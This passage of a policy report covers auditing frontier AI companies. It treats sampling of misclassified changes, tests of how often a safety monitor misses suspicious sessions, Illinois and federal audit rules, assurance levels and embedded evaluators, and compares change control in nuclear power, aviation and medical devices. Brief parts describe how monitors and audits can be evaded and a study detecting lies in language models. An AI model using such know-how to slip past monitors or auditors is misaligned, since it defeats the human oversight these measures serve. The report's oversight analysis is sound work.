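If Larkfield misclassified five changes, an auditor who samples 100 will probably miss all of them. The auditor would need to examine about 440 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every misclassified change they examine. If they recognise four out of five, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 rises from 58% to about 65%.

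Choosing the sample well helps more than enlarging it. Suppose 120 of the 980 changes affected tools, safeguards or access, and that group contains four of the five mistakes. An auditor who draws 60 changes from that group and 40 from the rest has only about a 6% chance of missing all five. But if all five mistakes are among the other 860 changes, that chance rises to 79%, so the auditor needs a reason to focus on one group, such as the previous year's findings.

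A sample of individual changes can also miss their combined effect. Each addition to the list of approved websites in the sample looks harmless, but by the end of December the list has grown from 60 entries to roughly 240. The auditor has to compare the whole December configuration with the reviewed baseline to see that the safety case no longer describes the system and that clause 6 of the statement is wrong.

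### Repeating tests on the version customers use

The auditor repeats the tests that the safety case relies on most, plus a few chosen at random so that the company can't predict them. One of these tests measures how often the monitor misses suspicious sessions. Larkfield measured a rate of 3%, and the limit is 5%. The auditor stages 1,000 new suspicious sessions, and the monitor misses 41, or 4.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 2.9% to 5.3%, so the true rate could be slightly above the limit, and the auditor stages more sessions before reaching a conclusion.

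These results are useful only if the tested system is the one customers use. The auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the production servers. Matching fingerprints show that the weights are identical, but not that the filters, standing instructions or routing around them are the same. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its routing rules for some users or at certain times of day. Larkfield's auditor therefore also sends requests through ordinary customer accounts at different hours, and finds that the cheaper model answers those sent at 3 a.m.

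Interviews are most useful once the auditor has specific questions. The engineer who wrote the routing rule explains that he thought the log was only for changes to the main model. Other engineers may have the same misunderstanding. The employee on night duty can describe how to stop the system but has never practised it. Staff may just repeat company policy, so an auditor shouldn't accept an interview as proof that anyone did the work.

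### What Illinois requires of the audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor's report must contain seven things:

- a description of whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
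- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them enough authority
- the names of the people who did the audit
- their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material" here. One auditor might treat Larkfield's routing rule as a single slip among 1,018 releases, while another might treat it as a failure of the control that the rest of the framework relies on.

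Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't require a licence or limit how many years a firm can audit the same company. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

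The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which nobody has yet settled for frontier AI. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Act describes a profession that doesn't exist.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The federal bill would also give its auditors timely access to staff and systems. The Illinois text covers only materials, so a company could argue that the auditor has no right to question employees or run the model. That argument seems weak, because it would be hard to write a detailed assessment of internal controls without talking to employees.

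The audited section of the Act also contains the duty to publish transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield promised little in its framework but called its safeguards highly effective on its website, the auditor would have to consider whether the website was misleading. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor has to examine it only where the framework covers it.

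Cooley warns clients that audit reports can show regulators where a company's governance is weak and may become evidence in litigation. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company that relies too heavily on privilege could leave the auditor with few candid documents to read.

### Why compliance is not the same as adequacy

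Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that its filter will stop at least 95% of dangerous biology questions. The auditor sends 1,000 such questions and the filter stops 960, so Larkfield has kept its promise. But if customers ask 20,000 dangerous questions a month, about 800 will get through at that rate. A compliance auditor doesn't have to judge whether that is tolerable, which depends on how much each answer helps an attacker and what the other safeguards catch.

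A company can also breach its framework without making anyone less safe, for example by running a monthly test ten days late on a system that hasn't changed.

The federal bill addresses these questions in two separate reviews. The yearly compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one but covers only the framework. A licensed verifier would assess adequacy, and that assessment would also cover governance, monitoring, and both internal and customer use of the company's models.

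The bill's test of adequacy weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. On a simple reading, a model with $5 billion in annual benefits would pass even with a 4% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $4 billion. At 6% it would fail. No verifier could reliably tell 4% from 6%, and most people would probably consider both intolerable. The government could require a better method, since the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set minimum requirements for these assessments under the bill.

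### The verifier's deadlines

| Action | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| a very large developer retains a verifier | one year after the government first licenses one with capacity for the work, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, whichever is later |
| verifier sends an assessment report to the developer and the Under Secretary | at least every six months |
| developer tells the verifier how it will act on the recommendations | 14 days after receiving the report |
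| verifier gives an opinion on whether those actions are adequate | 7 days after that |
| developer reports to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted copy | 30 days after receiving the report |
| verifier sends a supplemental report | 7 days after determining that an earlier conclusion or promise no longer holds |
| developer responds to the verifier | 7 days after receiving the supplemental report |
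| verifier gives an opinion on the response | 7 days after that |
| developer sends the response and opinion to the Under Secretary | 21 days after receiving the supplemental report |
| verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours |

The supplemental report is the bill's main review between scheduled assessments. A verifier would have to write one if new information, emerging capabilities or a material change to a model invalidated an earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate. It would also have to write one if the fixes it recommended would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the government was no longer true.

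Suppose Larkfield retrains a model on 1 June and the verifier determines on 20 June that the old finding no longer holds. The supplemental report is due by 27 June, Larkfield's response by 4 July, the verifier's opinion by 11 July, and the package for the Under Secretary by 18 July. The first deadline depends on the date of the verifier's determination, and the bill doesn't expressly require Larkfield to tell the verifier about each change. If the verifier has to ask for records, weeks could pass before any deadline applies. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident or a substantial modification.

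Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives them a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can write "substantially complied" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

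| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months; tests through the model's ordinary interface; company documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; documents that don't match practice; hidden systems or training; intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
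| AAL-2, moderate | several months at least; internal records, interviews, repeated tests | negligence; broken policies in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years; access to all models and decisions; continuous monitoring | most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware supplies | several million dollars a year |
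| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several separate teams; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates given earlier are highly uncertain. Automation could reduce the costs, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise. Some recent assessments have already reached AAL-1. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. AAL-4 might follow AAL-3, the level with automatically downgraded certificates, in late 2027, but this is equally uncertain and also depends on investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most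 advanced developers.

AAL-1 is poorly suited to testing Larkfield's statement because auditors at that level take most of what a company tells them at face value. They could report that nothing looked obviously wrong, but would probably miss the overnight routing rule. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they collect themselves and check that the tested model is the deployed one. They still assume that their sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level, so readers will have to estimate it from the methods the report describes.

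### How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors usually ask for more access to models, and companies resist to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether other resources can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internal calculation each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

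| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | more queries and a larger auditing network |
| detect whether a developer swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | access, particularly to the early stages of the calculation |
| detect lies in a model's replies | four open language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba | access to a single internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger auditing network |

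Deeper access didn't always help the auditing network with kinds of lies that were not in its training data, but using a larger network did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the resources are partly interchangeable, so a company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. Their results are a lower bound on the performance possible with each combination, since a better auditing method might do more with the same resources.

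The second task is closest to confirming that the tested model is the deployed one, and in that task extra queries were a poor substitute for access. But to test Larkfield's filter, an auditor needs to ask many questions and doesn't need to see the model's internals. These experiments didn't involve compliance audits, which rely mostly on logs, documents and interviews. Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers could study such audits in the same way.

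The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why auditors need complete records. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators had first planned to spend two days there, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. An auditor who had accepted the first set would have worked from incomplete evidence, even if OpenAI hadn't intended this.

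### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards this way. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. Larkfield's yearly auditor learned of the routing rule from a deployment record, whereas an embedded evaluator might have heard about it at a meeting before it went live.

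Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that funding is unsettled. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work but thinks pooled or government funding should take over in the long term. METR, which has also discussed taking part, would use its own money.

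On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic's direct funding does not by itself break any of these conditions, but Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic might break the one on significant business. It is also uncertain whether a firm with such a large joint investment could serve as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois, where neither company may have a financial interest in the other.

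### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

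The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says the claim that it seeks significant control isn't accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve whole reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

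The companies' answers do not remove the difference between commenting on a report and approving it. An evaluator can ignore a comment, but a right to approve reports would let Anthropic delay or block one by a new firm, whose independence the public has the least reason to trust. Redaction rules are also hard to settle in advance, because details of how a safeguard works may be both a trade secret and the main evidence that it fails.

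Companies can influence a report without formally controlling it. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but also that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected their judgement while drafting and redacting.

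A legal duty to publish can reduce this pressure. In Illinois, the company decides what to redact from the audit report, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows. Under the federal bill, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge redactions in the public copy of the verifier's report, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review them.

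### A supplement from inside

Gomez, Buick and colleagues have proposed that frontier AI companies set up an internal audit function, a team of employees who check the company's controls and report to the board independently of the staff they audit. Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, this team can examine changes throughout the year and check that the company has fixed problems found earlier.

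If Larkfield's internal auditors sampled 60 changes every quarter and the outside auditor then examined 100 different ones, they would cover 340 in total. The chance of missing all five misclassified changes would fall from 58% to about 12%. The outside auditor would need to repeat some of the internal checks before relying on them, because the internal team works for Larkfield. An internal team also doesn't satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires a third party.

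### After a qualified or adverse conclusion

Financial auditors give a qualified opinion when the accounts are sound except for stated matters, and an adverse opinion when they are not sound overall. Neither the Illinois Act nor the federal bill uses these terms, but the distinction is useful. In the table, the second column summarises existing or proposed rules, and the last two columns illustrate what should follow.

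| Regime | What the rules provide | After a qualified conclusion | After an adverse conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | no required audit; the attorney general can sue over a broken framework | a company that commissioned an audit corrects any public statement that the finding contradicts | the company also stops new releases until it follows its framework again |
| Illinois | publication, but no express duty to repair; the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the framework | a public repair plan with dates, and a retest by the auditor | an investigation by the attorney general, and a return to the last reviewed configuration where the fault affects safety |
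| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | publication; daily penalties and court orders for violations | the same as in Illinois | a court order if the company doesn't repair the fault promptly |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | the deadlines above; extra assessments; regulations on when corrective action is mandatory | an extra assessment of the repair | limits on the affected use until the verifier finds the repair adequate |
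| EU Code and AI Act | no audit opinion; an updated Model Report if a finding materially undermines the safety justification | an update of the affected part | a full reassessment, and an order to restrict or withdraw the model if the risk warrants it |
| embedded evaluation | whatever the contract and company policy provide | a published finding and a follow-up date | immediate notice to the board, and to regulators where the contract allows it |

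The federal government could use its emergency power only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan says breaking an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order if the company requested a hearing. A verifier could therefore find a company's safeguards inadequate without giving the government grounds to stop the model.

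An auditor may also be unable to reach a conclusion, for instance because the company withheld records. The bill requires verifiers to describe such limits. The company should then get a new deadline to provide access, and if it misses that deadline, the response should be the same as for an adverse conclusion. Treating a missing conclusion as a pass would reward the company for withholding evidence.

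Larkfield would probably receive a qualified conclusion. It followed most of its framework, but it changed a filter without a retest and let the list of websites grow beyond what the safety case covers. It should switch off the routing rule the same day and reduce the list to sites it has reviewed together. The chief technology officer should then correct clauses 3, 5 and 6 of the statement, and the auditor should search the deployment history again for changes by other engineers who misunderstood what belonged in the log.

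## How do nuclear power, aviation and medical devices decide which changes need approval?

Nuclear plants, airliners and medical devices also change after a regulator has judged them safe, and no regulator could re-examine a whole plant every time someone replaced a valve. In the United States, all three industries let the company decide first whether a change needs approval. The company compares theproposed change with a documented baseline and asks the regulator for approval only if the change meets certain criteria. The industries differ in how precise those criteria are and in whether the regulator learns about changes that don't meet them.

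### Nuclear power

A reactor's baseline is its safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses how it would cope with a set of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe. The rule on changes is 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The text in force in July 2026, from eCFR, the official online copy of federal regulations, lets an operator change the plant or its procedures without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets one of eight criteria.

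The operator first checks that no more specific rule applies. It then screens the change by asking whether it affects a safety-relevant function described in the report, the way staff control that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. Most changes need no further evaluation. The operator evaluates the rest against the eight criteria, and if a change meets any of them, the operator needs a licence amendment before making it.

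The numbers below come from NEI 96-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed it in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). The last column only illustrates what each criterion might mean for an AI product.

| The operator needs approval if the change would | What the guidance or rule allows | Rough counterpart in an AI product |
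|---|---|---|
| more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the report | roughly a 10% increase, or a result below one in a million a year | known kinds of attack succeed more often |
| more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | up to a doubling | a filter misses more dangerous requests |
| more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report | 10% of the remaining gap to the dose limit, with a cap | an agent that goes wrong can reach more accounts |
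| more than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction | the same | a request that gets past the filter receives more useful help |
| make a different type of accident possible | nothing | a chatbot that can now run code can attack a network |
| make a malfunction with a different result possible | nothing | a monitor that used to stop all work when it failed now lets work continue |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | nothing | sessions run longer than the safety case permits |
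| depart from the report's method of analysis | results that are conservative or essentially the same, or a method the NRC has approved for that use | the team switches to a new test harness |

If Larkfield's cheaper filter missed 5% of dangerous requests where the old one missed 1%, its failure rate would be five times as high, and Larkfield would have needed approval under a rule like the second one. The new ability to run code would have met the fifth criterion, however unlikely an attack was.

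Software changes are hard to classify even for the nuclear industry. If a plant replaces two separate analogue controls with two copies of the same digital one, a single bug can disable both. That may count as a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated. The Nuclear Energy Institute later wrote a separate appendix on digital changes.

### A dose example

The rule didn't always allow minimal increases. Operators had applied the older criteria inconsistently, and NRC (1999) records that in March 1998 the commissioners told staff to draft a rule allowing such increases.

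Suppose the report calculates that if workers dropped a fuel assembly, a person at the edge of the site would receive a dose of 50 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose.) The regulatory limit is 300 rem, and the plan that NRC staff use to review applications gives a lower guideline of 75 rem for this accident. The allowance for a minimal increase is

10% × (300 − 50) = 25 rem.

A change that raises the dose to 70 rem uses 20 rem of the allowance and stays below 75, so the operator doesn't need approval under this criterion. A change that raises it to 80 rem fails both tests.

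After the first change, 70 rem becomes the new starting point, because the rule treats changes already made as part of the safety report. This is the moving baseline that caused trouble in Larkfield's capability tests. If only the 10% allowance applied, an operator that used it up ten times in a row could raise the dose to

300 − 250 × 0.9^10 ≈ 213 rem

without asking anyone. The fixed guideline of 75 rem prevents this. Once the dose has reached 70, only 5 rem are left, whatever the formula allows.

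The 10% figure is a convention. In comments the NRC published, the agency's own advisers objected that the figure lacked sufficient justification, although NRC staff and the industry agreed with it. This may encourage AI developers, since a margin can apparently be useful for decades without a rigorous derivation if people set it in advance and something else limits the total.

### What the NRC hears about

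An operator must write an evaluation for every change it makes without approval, explaining why no amendment was necessary. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of tests and changed procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. If a new plant has a combined licence to build and operate, the operator must send these reports at least every six months before start-up.

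An amendment can take much longer than an internal evaluation. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that amendments usually follow a 12-month schedule under the procedures for contested cases that the NRC adopted in November 2026.

The last of the eight criteria may be the most useful one for AI. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, cites a 1997 staff finding that an operator can't compare results from two different methods and has to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. Comparing Sol's score on the plain ARC harness with Astra's on the adapter is the mistake this principle is meant to prevent.

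The same proposal would let operators use calculated risk to show that a change meets neither of the first two criteria. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a change would have to add less than 5 × 10^-7 per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage, and the plant's total frequency would have to stay below 10^-4. A plant that started at 2 × 10^-5 could make about 160 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching that limit.

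Operators would also have to maintain safety margins and several independent layers of protection. The committee supports the proposal overall but points out that the guidance hardly explains how to judge whether a change preserves these margins and layers. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review an amendment. The committee recommends that staff focus their early audits on the changes operators approve themselves under the new provision.

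A second part of the proposal would let the NRC approve an operator's process for checking its computer models, so that the operator could improve some models without a separate approval each time. An AI regulator could treat a developer's capability tests the same way, because testing methods for AI also need to improve constantly.

Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal seems to have still been pending in October. That month, the NRC described a different rule as its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind both, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

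### Aviation

An aircraft's baseline is its type design, which consists of the drawings, materials and limits that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in the type certificate. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, apart from special categories such as changes that affect noise.

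An aircraft manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting the supporting data. For a major change, it has to show that the changed aircraft meets the applicable standards, and the FAA has to approve the change. Large manufacturers such as Boeing do much of this through their own employees, whom the FAA authorises to act on its behalf, including by approving their company's designs.

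Safety standards also get stricter over the decades, so someone has to decide which edition applies to a changed aircraft. Under 14 CFR 21.101, the default is the edition in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer can use an older edition in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change isn't significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question.
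- Meeting the newer standard would be impractical or wouldn't add materially to safety.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA's guidance gives converting a passenger airliner into a freighter as an example. The FAA must also consider all earlier relevant design changes when it makes this decision, so a manufacturer can't avoid the newer standards simply by splitting a big redesign into small steps.

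The exceptions can last a long time. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and certified the 737 MAX in 2017 by amending the same certificate. The MAX had to meet many newer standards, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that bringing the cockpit alerts fully up to date would be impractical.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move that surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

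False sensor readings activated MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. On the Indonesian flight, the pilots had counteracted MCAS more than 20 times.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments as MCAS evolved, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the increase in MCAS's authority. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they didn't.

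The National Transportation Safety Board also found that when Boeing used a simulator to check whether pilots could cope with unwanted MCAS movements, it hadn't simulated the sensor fault that could cause them. The pilots therefore didn't face the other alarms that came with such a fault. According to the 2020 report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had recorded that a typical pilot would react in about four seconds and that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in 2012.

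Boeing expanded MCAS before the FAA had certified the MAX, so a rule about changes to an approved design wouldn't have covered the expansion. An AI developer can make the same mistake. Suppose Larkfield tests an early version of a model for hacking ability in November, trains it for six more weeks and releases it in January. If nobody repeats the tests, the safety case describes the November version, yet it would count as a valid baseline under a review duty that begins at release.

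The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended evaluating each change for its effect on the whole aircraft. In December 2020 Congress required makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes that would materially alter that information. An equivalent duty for AI developers would cover the period between the main evaluation and release, when they change models most.

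### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Later changes are measured against the version that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

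The word "could" means that a manufacturer has to assess a change before it has test results. For software, the FDA's guidance from 2017 sets out a series of questions, which in simplified form are:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer records its reasoning and doesn't need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification of the last cleared version? The same applies.
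3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that existing measures don't control, or does controlling such a risk require a new or altered measure? If so, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance closely tied to the intended use? If so, it also needs a new 510(k).

The manufacturer then tests the change and returns to the questions if the results are unexpected. It must compare the device with the last cleared version and consider changes individually and together, as Larkfield does with its reviewed baseline. The first two questions would also suit AI, since they allow urgent repairs to proceed quickly without exempting everything a company calls a repair.

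A manufacturer doesn't have to send the FDA a regular list of the changes it decided not to submit under the 510(k) route. Inspectors can ask for the records, but the FDA knows less about these changes than the NRC does about changes at a reactor.

### Approving future changes

A manufacturer that plans to retrain an AI device every few months would need a new 510(k) again and again. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which covers specified future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices dates in its present form from August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

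- a description of the changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and delivering updates, with acceptance limits
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact

If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the changes without a new submission. The device has to keep its intended use.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its approved plan allows the company to retrain the software on new images and to support more models of X-ray machine. The company must test each update on 2,000 images never used for training, 600 of which show a collapsed lung. The lower end of a 95% interval must be at least 90% for the share of collapsed lungs the software flags, and at least 88% for the share of other images it leaves unflagged.

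The first update flags 564 of the 600 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The interval runs from 92.1% to 95.9%, so the update passes this test. It correctly leaves 1,246 of the other 1,400 images unflagged, or 89%, with an interval from 87.4% to 90.6%. The lower end is under 88%, so the company can't release the update under the plan, even if it finds more collapsed lungs than the version on sale. The company could submit a new 510(k) and argue that the extra false alarms are worth it.

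Instead, its engineers retrain the software. The second update again passes the test for collapsed lungs, and it correctly leaves 1,274 of the other images, or 91%, unflagged. The confidence interval starts at 89.5%, so the company can release the update. The plan should limit how often the company may reuse the same 2,000 images, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If the company wants the software to detect broken ribs as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

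Approving a retraining procedure doesn't replace the acceptance test, because the same setup can succeed in one run and fail in another. Choi and colleagues ran 36 setups 59 times each and found that one that never failed on one task could fail in most runs after they adapted it to a related task. None of the documentation they surveyed for 300 fine-tuned language models reported how often training failed. If all 59 runs of a setup succeed, there is good evidence that its failure rate is below 5%, since a setup that fails 5% of the time would have only a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 runs (0.95^59). A regulator could ask for a count of failures over repeated runs before approving a plan.

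Congress also limited drift from one product to the next. To show that a new device is equivalent to an older one, a manufacturer must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, not a version changed later under the plan.

### Comparison with frontier AI

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medical devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented baseline | safety analysis report, including changes made since | type design and the standards it had to meet | last cleared version | Model Report for signatories of the EU Code; otherwise whatever the company records |
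| Purpose | producing power at one site | flight within stated limits | a stated intended use | almost anything a user asks for |
| Known accident sequences | a list with an analysis of each | failure conditions, ranked by severity | hazards to patients and users | some scenarios, mainly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
| Screening question | does the change meet any of eight criteria? | does it have an appreciable effect on airworthiness? | could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | US states: the developer's own criterion; EU Code: does it materially undermine the safety justification? |
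| Who decides first | operator | manufacturer, partly through employees acting for the FAA | manufacturer | developer |
| How the rules deal with accumulated changes | a fixed cap on doses | the FAA considers earlier relevant changes | comparison with the last cleared version | comparison with a fully assessed model under the EU Code; no rule in the US states |
| What the regulator hears about changes made without its approval | a report at least every 24 months | depends on the accepted method | usually nothing unless it inspects | updated reports under the EU Code; little in the US states |
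| What needs prior approval | a change that meets any of the criteria | major changes | significant changes outside an approved plan | nothing |

Nuclear power, aviation and medical devices all have a documented baseline, a bounded purpose and a body of known accident sequences. A general-purpose model has no bounded purpose. Its documented baseline and its set of known accident sequences are only partial, but developers could expand both.

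A developer could now document the baseline by recording the weights, tools, safeguards, settings and permissions that a safety conclusion covers. But a list of parts is less informative for a model than for a reactor, because engineers know which pump cools the core and nobody can reliably identify the weights that give a model its hacking ability. Developers can therefore screen changes to tools, filters and access on paper, but retraining needs at least a short test.

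A company can give a product a bounded purpose even if the underlying model has none. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, Ferrario (2026) argues that providers of high-risk systems should describe each system's intended purpose precisely enough to test, even if the system generates content. "Writes code in a sandbox and downloads files from 60 approved sites" would be a reasonable start. The boundary holds only while the company controls the product, so it wouldn't apply to a model that people can download.

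A system's purpose also has to be defined by more than one score. In a case Ferrario describes, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system overnight for about a month while hospital engineers make their own changes. The system's accuracy stays the same, so a benchmark comparison would find no material change, and the provider insists it is still the same system. Clinicians disagree, partly because its explanations for different patients have become practically identical and are no longer useful to families.

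Developers can also write down accident sequences for known hazards. For example, a network attack requires finding a flaw, getting in, avoiding detection and doing damage. A team can test each step and the safeguard against it. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack add sequences that nobody had listed. The list will still be incomplete, and a developer can't assume that an unlisted hazard is rare.

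### What developers could borrow now

An AI company can adopt some of these practices without understanding how its model works. It can write down why a change needs no review, use the same test method before and after each change, and limit both the risk that each change adds and the total increase. It can also treat a new type of accident as a reason for review without estimating its probability.

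The periodic list of changes made without approval would probably be the most useful practice to borrow. In the year its statement covered, Larkfield classified 980 changes as not material. If it sent a regulator one line on each, with the reason, officials could pick out a change to a filter and ask for the test results. None of the American frontier laws requires such a list. The lists would have to be much more frequent than nuclear power's, which are due every 24 months, because the length of task that the best models can do grows 64-fold in that time if it doubles every four months.

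Predetermined plans could work for changes whose effects a developer can bound. A regulator might let Larkfield replace its biology filter whenever the new one blocks at least as many dangerous questions in a fixed test, or add approved websites up to a limit of 100, excluding any site where the public can post. Further reinforcement learning is a poor fit for such plans, as it is for the EU's exemption for planned changes, because its results are too hard to predict.

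### Does the analogy fail?

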